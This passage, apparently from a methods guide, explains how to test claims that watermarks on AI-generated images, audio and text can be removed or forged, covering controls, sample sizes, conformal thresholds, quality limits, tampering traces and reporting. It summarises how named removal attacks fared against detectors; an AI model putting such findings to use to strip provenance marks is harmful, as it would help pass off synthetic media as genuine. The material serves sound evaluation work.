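| Watermark added to real speech | Clips wrongly flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| PerTh | 13% |
| SilentCipher | 10% |
| AudioSeal | 7% |
| WavMark | 0% |

The explanation for the largest increase is convincing because the vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of speech with PerTh marks. The smaller differences amount to a few clips each and might not recur with other recordings.

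If a tester adds a forged watermark to a real recording and a general detector's output changes to "AI-generated", that change doesn't show that the forgery worked. The output doesn't identify whose watermark the detector found, or even indicate that it found one. In this experiment, watermarks from several different developers also made the detector more likely to label a recording AI-generated.

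Removal tests have the opposite problem. When fakes lacked the watermark, the laboratory detector missed far more of them, but the commercial one still flagged nearly all of them because it had also learned to recognise synthetic speech. A tester who removed PerTh perfectly would therefore see a large effect on the first general detector and almost none on the second. The difference comes from their training data, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

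Müller and Debus fixed their own detector by training it on marked and unmarked copies of both real and fake speech. Adding a watermark to real recordings then changed its false positive rate by less than one percentage point. This makes the detector a fairer test of whether a voice is real, but almost useless for telling whether a watermark is present.

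## Samples, controls, thresholds and quality: designing the test

A fair test of a removal or forgery claim needs from a few dozen to a few thousand items, depending on what it has to establish. The steps below assume the tester can use the vendor's detector. They also work with a substitute detector, but the result then applies only to the substitute.

### Before the first check

The tester first writes down the claim, the number of items, the quality limit and the answers that will count as success. An item counts as a removal only if it passes the before-and-after checks and is still usable. The tester records abstentions and failed uploads in their own column.

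Adjustments to the attack should be made on items separate from those used in the final test. Suppose a developer tries eight versions of an attack on 20 pictures each, and every version truly removes 70% of marks. If the results vary independently, the best version will score about 84% on average, with the excess due only to luck. On a fresh set of pictures, it would score around 70%.

The tester also needs to know whether each item carries the watermark, and a vendor's announcement date is a poor guide. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* sorted its 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 model by the day people had posted them. OpenAI's checker found SynthID in none of the 145 posted by 24 April 2026, and in 36 of the 55 posted from 25 April onward. OpenAI did not announce the watermark until 19 May, so a tester who used pictures from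 early May as unmarked controls would probably have included many marked ones. The model had launched on 21 April, so only output from its first four days is likely to be suitable for unmarked controls.

### Running the controls

Each control rules out a different mistaken explanation of the result.

| Item submitted | Expected answer | What a different answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Marked item before the attack | Watermark | The item cannot count as a removal |
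| Untouched copy, checked again at the end | Watermark | The detector has changed or failed |
| Marked item after a harmless edit, such as recompression | Watermark | Ordinary handling may explain some of the losses |
| Unmarked item | No watermark | A false positive, or a fault in the website or chatbot |
| Unmarked item after a removal attack | No watermark | The attack's processing triggers the detector |

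The tester should strip the metadata from every file, including the controls, and save them all in the same format and at the same size. Otherwise differences between the files can be mistaken for differences between the pictures. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) compared ordinary pictures with the output of UnMarker, the frequency-based attack. The attacked files averaged 485 kilobytes and the ordinary ones 366. File size alone identified the attacked picture in a random pair 76.5% of the time. After the researchers converted everything to uncompressed files of equal size, file size did no better than guessing.

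*Beyond Generation* found that Gemini was significantly better at recognising its own pictures when they carried its visible logo, so a tester who uses Gemini should crop the logo from all the pictures or none.

The person who submits the files should not know which ones have been attacked. This matters little when a website answers yes or no, but a vague chatbot reply can be interpreted in more than one way. Shuffling the files also helps expose faults like the one that made Gemini repeat an earlier file's result.

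Submitting some files several times, on different days, shows whether the detector's results are stable. The repeats don't enlarge the sample, since checking each of 20 pictures three times still provides evidence about only 20 pictures. Tamim and Khan ran their paraphrasing experiments twice with the same random seeds and got identical outputs. They correctly treated the second run as a check on reproducibility, not as new data.

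The tester also logs the dates and versions for every file.

### Counting removals

Suppose a tester collects 100 pictures that should carry a watermark and checks them before and after an attack. The numbers here are invented.

| | Detected after | Not detected after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected before | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Not detected before | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Someone could report three different removal rates from this table. The detector found no mark in 74% of the attacked pictures, but that figure includes 38 in which it had found no mark before the attack. Dividing the 36 lost marks by all 100 pictures gives 36%, which counts pictures that had no detected mark before the attack as failed attacks. The correct rate is 36 out of 60, or 60%, because only those 60 pictures had a detectable mark to remove.

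Tamim and Khan's results show how much these rates can differ. Their 98.3% removal rate for SynthID-Text would be 24.6% if calculated over all 236 paraphrases, and their 100% rate for Unigram would be 13.4%.

Some items detected before the attack passed the threshold only by luck, so the tester should also apply the harmless edit to copies of the same 60 pictures. If recompression alone makes six marks undetectable, ordinary handling could explain about 10 of the attack's 60 percentage points. The two pictures that gained a detection also suggest that some scores are close to the threshold.

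### How many items are enough

Twenty removals in 20 attempts sounds conclusive, but a method with a true removal rate of *p* achieves it with probability *p*²⁰. At a rate of 83%, that probability is 2.5%, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 83% to 100%. MarkNull's 20-picture SynthID test could not have given a narrower one. (The 86% mentioned earlier for that test is a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% allowance for error at the low end.)

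Less perfect results leave wider intervals. The table assumes that 80% of the marks disappear in the test.

| Pictures detected before the attack | Marks removed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 60 | 48 | 68% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

A tester checking a claim that a method removes "at least 80%" of marks can work out in advance which results would support or refute it. With 60 pictures and a 5% allowance for error in each direction, 54 or more removals would support the claim, 42 or fewer would refute it, and 43 to 53 would leave it undecided. Even a method with a true removal rate of 90% would reach 54 only about 61% of the time. With 200 pictures, the same method would reach the required 170 removals more than 99% of the time.

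Checking 200 pictures three times each would take 60 days at Google's limit of about ten checks a day. The *Abductive Corroboration* study ran about 100 pictures a day through OpenAI's checker. At that pace, the same test would take six days.

Confirming a low false positive rate takes many more items. If a detector wrongly flags a share *r* of unmarked items, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* items is (1 − r)ⁿ. With *r* at 0.1% and *n* at 3,000, that chance is 5%. A tester who sees no false alarms in 3,000 unmarked items can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. For other sample sizes with no false alarms, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of items. If there is one false alarm, the tester needs about 4,700 items to support the same 0.1% limit.

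*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* gives slightly higher limits because it uses two-sided intervals. Its limits are 1.83% for no false alarms in 200 items and 0.18% for none in 2,000.

Thirty unmarked pictures are enough for a removal test. If none of them triggers a false alarm, the false positive rate is at most about 10%, which rules out a website or chatbot that reports a mark in everything. Checking 3,000 would take an outsider with ten checks a day 300 days. In a forgery test, checking each photograph before the attempt gives most of the protection needed. Developers who claim a 0.1% false positive rate for a home-made detector should run it on thousands of unmarked pictures, which they can do overnight.

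All these calculations assume independent items. Ten edited versions of one picture are closer to one item than to ten.

### Setting the threshold

A detector's raw score means little until someone compares it with the scores of unmarked items. Gowal and colleagues recommend doing this with a conformal p-value, which requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The vendor sets aside *n* unmarked items for calibration and scores them all. For a new item,

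p = (1 + number of calibration items that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1).

Suppose there are nine calibration items. If two of them score at least as high as the new picture, *p* is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. If none does, *p* is 1 ÷ 10, the lowest value possible. With only nine items, then, no score could justify a false positive rate below 10%. A rate of 0.1% requires 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) to be 0.001 or less, so *n* must be at least 999.

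An unmarked picture from the same source as the calibration items is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 999 calibration items, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The probability that a picture carries a mark also depends on how common marked pictures are, so a low p-value alone doesn't give that probability.

The 0.1% is an average over all possible calibration sets. Google follows the method in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021), which warns that an "unlucky" set can produce too many false positives. With 999 items, the detector flags anything that scores above the highest of them. Its true false positive rate exceeds *r* if none of the 999 fell in the top share *r* of unmarked scores, which has probability (1 − r)⁹⁹⁹. The true rate therefore has a 37% chance of being above 0.1% and a 5% chance of being above 0.3%.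 Being 95% confident that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items, the same number as when counting false alarms.

A vendor can calculate a second p-value by counting the marked calibration items that score at least as low as the new item. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) use the two p-values to decide when a text detector should abstain. If a text fits both the marked and unmarked groups, the evidence is too weak for a verdict. If it fits neither, the cause may be an attack or the wrong detector version, and someone should investigate.

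A detector's error rate can rise sharply when the calibration texts don't resemble the test texts. In one simulation, researchers set a detector to report "not supported" for no more than 10% of watermarked texts and calibrated it on unedited ones. When they replaced 15% of the tokens in new watermarked texts, the detector reported "not supported" for 80% to 99.8% of them, depending on their length and predictability. Calibrating it on texts edited in the same way returned the error rate to about 10%, although the detector abstained much more often in some conditions. A vendor's stated error rate for unedited text therefore can't be assumed to hold for paraphrased text.

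The test also has to account for text length. In the same simulation, with a tenth of the tokens replaced, the detector confirmed the watermark in 24% of 200-token texts and 90% of 3,200-token texts. A tester who used only short passages could conclude that an attack was effective when the detector missed the watermark because the texts were short.

A test calibrated on edited items should still use one threshold for all edits. Gowal and colleagues point out that a deployed detector has only one threshold, so picking the best one for each edit makes a watermark look more robust than it is. Their benchmark used a single threshold for all 30 edits. They allow several edited versions of the same image in the calibration set, but this doubles the guaranteed limit on false positives from 0.1% to 0.2%. They cite evidence that the actual rate doesn't rise.

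Outsiders can't calculate p-values for Google's public detector because it doesn't show scores. They can for a home-made or reimplemented detector, and they can ask a vendor how many calibration items its stated rate is based on.

### Quality limits

Because ruining a picture doesn't count as removing its mark, testers need a limit on damage. They usually start with automatic measures.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures the average size of the pixel changes. For pixels with 256 brightness levels,

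PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ average squared change),

and higher is better. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in small areas of the two pictures. A value of 1 means that they are identical. LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network trained to recognise images and measures how much the network's internal values differ. Lower is better, and 0 means no difference.

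PSNR has the same weakness as the BOWS contests' quality measure. Brightening every pixel of a 512 by 512 picture by five levels, which few people would notice, gives a PSNR of about 34. Changing a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by 100 levels could put an obvious blotch on someone's face, yet it gives a better PSNR of about 36.

Gowal and colleagues compared five automatic measures, including these three, with human ratings of watermarked pictures. They report "little correlation" in one place, but elsewhere say that the measures tend to agree with human ratings but miss obvious flaws, especially small ones. Two watermarks, VideoSeal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q, scored well on the automatic measures, but people rated them poorly. The study compared too few watermarks to establish how closely the measures follow human judgement in general, but it shows that a good score can't replace looking at the pictures.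 *WAVES* combined several measures for a similar reason, although a combined score can still miss a flaw that all of them miss.

Google's rating study is a useful example of how to test picture quality. For each watermark, the researchers collected 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones, asking people to look for flaws in one picture at a time. They also inserted ten pictures with obvious damage and excluded raters who recognised less than 70% of them. They then compared the flaws reported in marked and unmarked pictures. The comparison is necessary because people find flaws in untouched AI pictures too. If raters complain about 12% of attacked pictures and 10% of untouched ones, the attack probably added about two percentage points to the complaint rate.

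A removal test also needs a side-by-side comparison with the original, because an attack can produce a flawless picture that shows a different person. Raters should check that the faces, writing and setting are the same. Including some pairs of identical pictures would show how often raters report differences that don't exist.

The quality limit and the removal rule have to apply to the same items. If 80% of attacked pictures lose their watermarks and 80% look acceptable, the share that meets both conditions could be from 60% to 80%.

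Quality limits can change which attack works best. In Li and colleagues' tests on ordinary web text, SIRA, an attack that rewrites only suspicious passages, removed text watermarks most often. When the rewritten text also had to pass an automatic quality check, asking a language model to rewrite everything succeeded most often.

### Should a removal leave no trace?

Goonatilake and Ateniese argue that a watermark removal can fail even when the picture looks clean and the mark is gone. If the attack leaves a recognisable trace, an investigator can still tell that someone has tampered with the picture. They call the requirement to leave no such trace forensic stealth.

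The researchers trained a separate tampering detector for each of six attacks, using ordinary pictures and that attack's output. With a target false positive rate of 1%, every detector caught at least 99% of the attacked pictures. The researchers then ran five of the attacks on 150 watermarked pictures each and checked whether each output's watermark was gone, its LPIPS was no more than 0.35, and the tampering detector missed it.

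| Attack | Mark removed | Acceptable quality | Both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ (regeneration) | 96 | 150 | 96 | 0 |
| WatermarkAttacker (regeneration) | 1 | 150 | 1 | 0 |
| NFPA (changes the latent) | 150 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| *Watermarks in the Sand* (repeated repainting) | 150 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| Total out of 750 | 547 | 520 | 317 | 1 |

The "both" column is calculated from the published counts, which is possible because every attack met one of the first two conditions on all 150 pictures. By the usual standard, 317 of the 750 outputs were successful removals, but only one of those also escaped the tampering detector.

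The tests used a research watermark based on pseudorandom codes, designed so that nobody without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. The removal rates therefore don't apply to SynthID. The researchers chose the quality limit of 0.35, and a different limit would change the results for NFPA and *Watermarks in the Sand*.

The tampering detectors had a large advantage because they were trained on thousands of outputs from the same attack they were tested on. A platform facing an unfamiliar attack would have no such examples. Ordinary handling can also weaken the traces. When the researchers recompressed UnMarker's output as JPEG files, detection fell to 70% at the same target false positive rate.

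Whether the third condition is fair depends on the claim. Someone who wants to pass off a fake photograph as genuine needs to avoid suspicion, so a detectable trace may defeat the purpose. But a developer who claims only to remove a watermark has succeeded once the vendor's detector no longer finds it in a usable picture. The vendor can't refute that claim by showing that a different detector detects the editing.

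A trace of editing is also weaker evidence than a watermark, because it doesn't show who made the picture or whether AI was involved. Goonatilake and Ateniese note, for example, that cropping and resizing can erase the kind of watermark they studied. People often crop and resize photographs, so a trace of these edits doesn't reveal motive. *RemTraceNet* (2026), which describes another detector of removal attacks, acknowledges that its experiments didn't test whether the detector could distinguish malicious removal from every kind of harmless processing.

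When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags wrong. Among a million ordinary pictures and 1,000 attacked ones, a detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 990 attacked pictures and 10,000 ordinary ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. Goonatilake and Ateniese recommend using the scores for screening, not as proof.

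The traces may not be permanent either. The researchers proved that an attack could in principle meet all three conditions, but only under idealised assumptions that nobody knows how to satisfy for real image generators. Their attempt to build one failed on all 30 test pictures. In 26, the attack removed the mark but the tampering detector flagged the editing. In the other four, the detector did not flag the editing but the mark survived.

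Testers should therefore report tampering traces separately. These traces affect whether an attacker could deny altering a picture, but testers shouldn't use them to judge whether the watermark was removed.

### What to report

A vendor that denies a claim should meet the same standard as the person making it. Google's response to reverse-SynthID contained no test results. A vendor could publish detection counts without revealing its key or threshold. If it ran the published method on 200 newly marked pictures and its detector still detected the mark in 190 of them, the removal rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 9%.

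Signed results would help both sides. According to Delbianco and colleagues, the EU code of practice calls for downloadable, digitally signed detection results. They propose that each result include a hash of the file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), the time, the detector version and the calibration set. A reviewer could then confirm which file the detector had checked, without relying on a screenshot.

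| Subject | A researcher making a claim reports | A vendor denying it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the method does, to which product, how often, at what cost and with what access | Which part of the claim is wrong |
| Items | Number, source and generation dates | The same, and whether it ran the published method unchanged |
| Ground truth | Evidence that each item was marked or unmarked | Whether its own records agree |
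| Detector | Route, version if shown and date of every check | Whether it used the public detector or an internal one, and any update since the claim |
| Results | The full before-and-after table, with abstentions separate and a 95% interval | The same |
| Controls | Results for untouched copies, harmless edits, and unmarked items with and without the attack | Its false positive rate, and the number and kind of items used to measure it |
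| Tuning | Versions tried, queries used, and whether the test items were new | Whether it adjusted the detector on the items it then tested |
| Quality | The limit set in advance, human ratings, and the number of items that passed both tests | Which items it considers unusable, and why |
| Tampering traces | A separate result, if tested | A separate result, with the error rate on ordinary edits |
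| Evidence | Original and edited files for an independent reviewer, with hashes and any signed results | Signed results for the same files |
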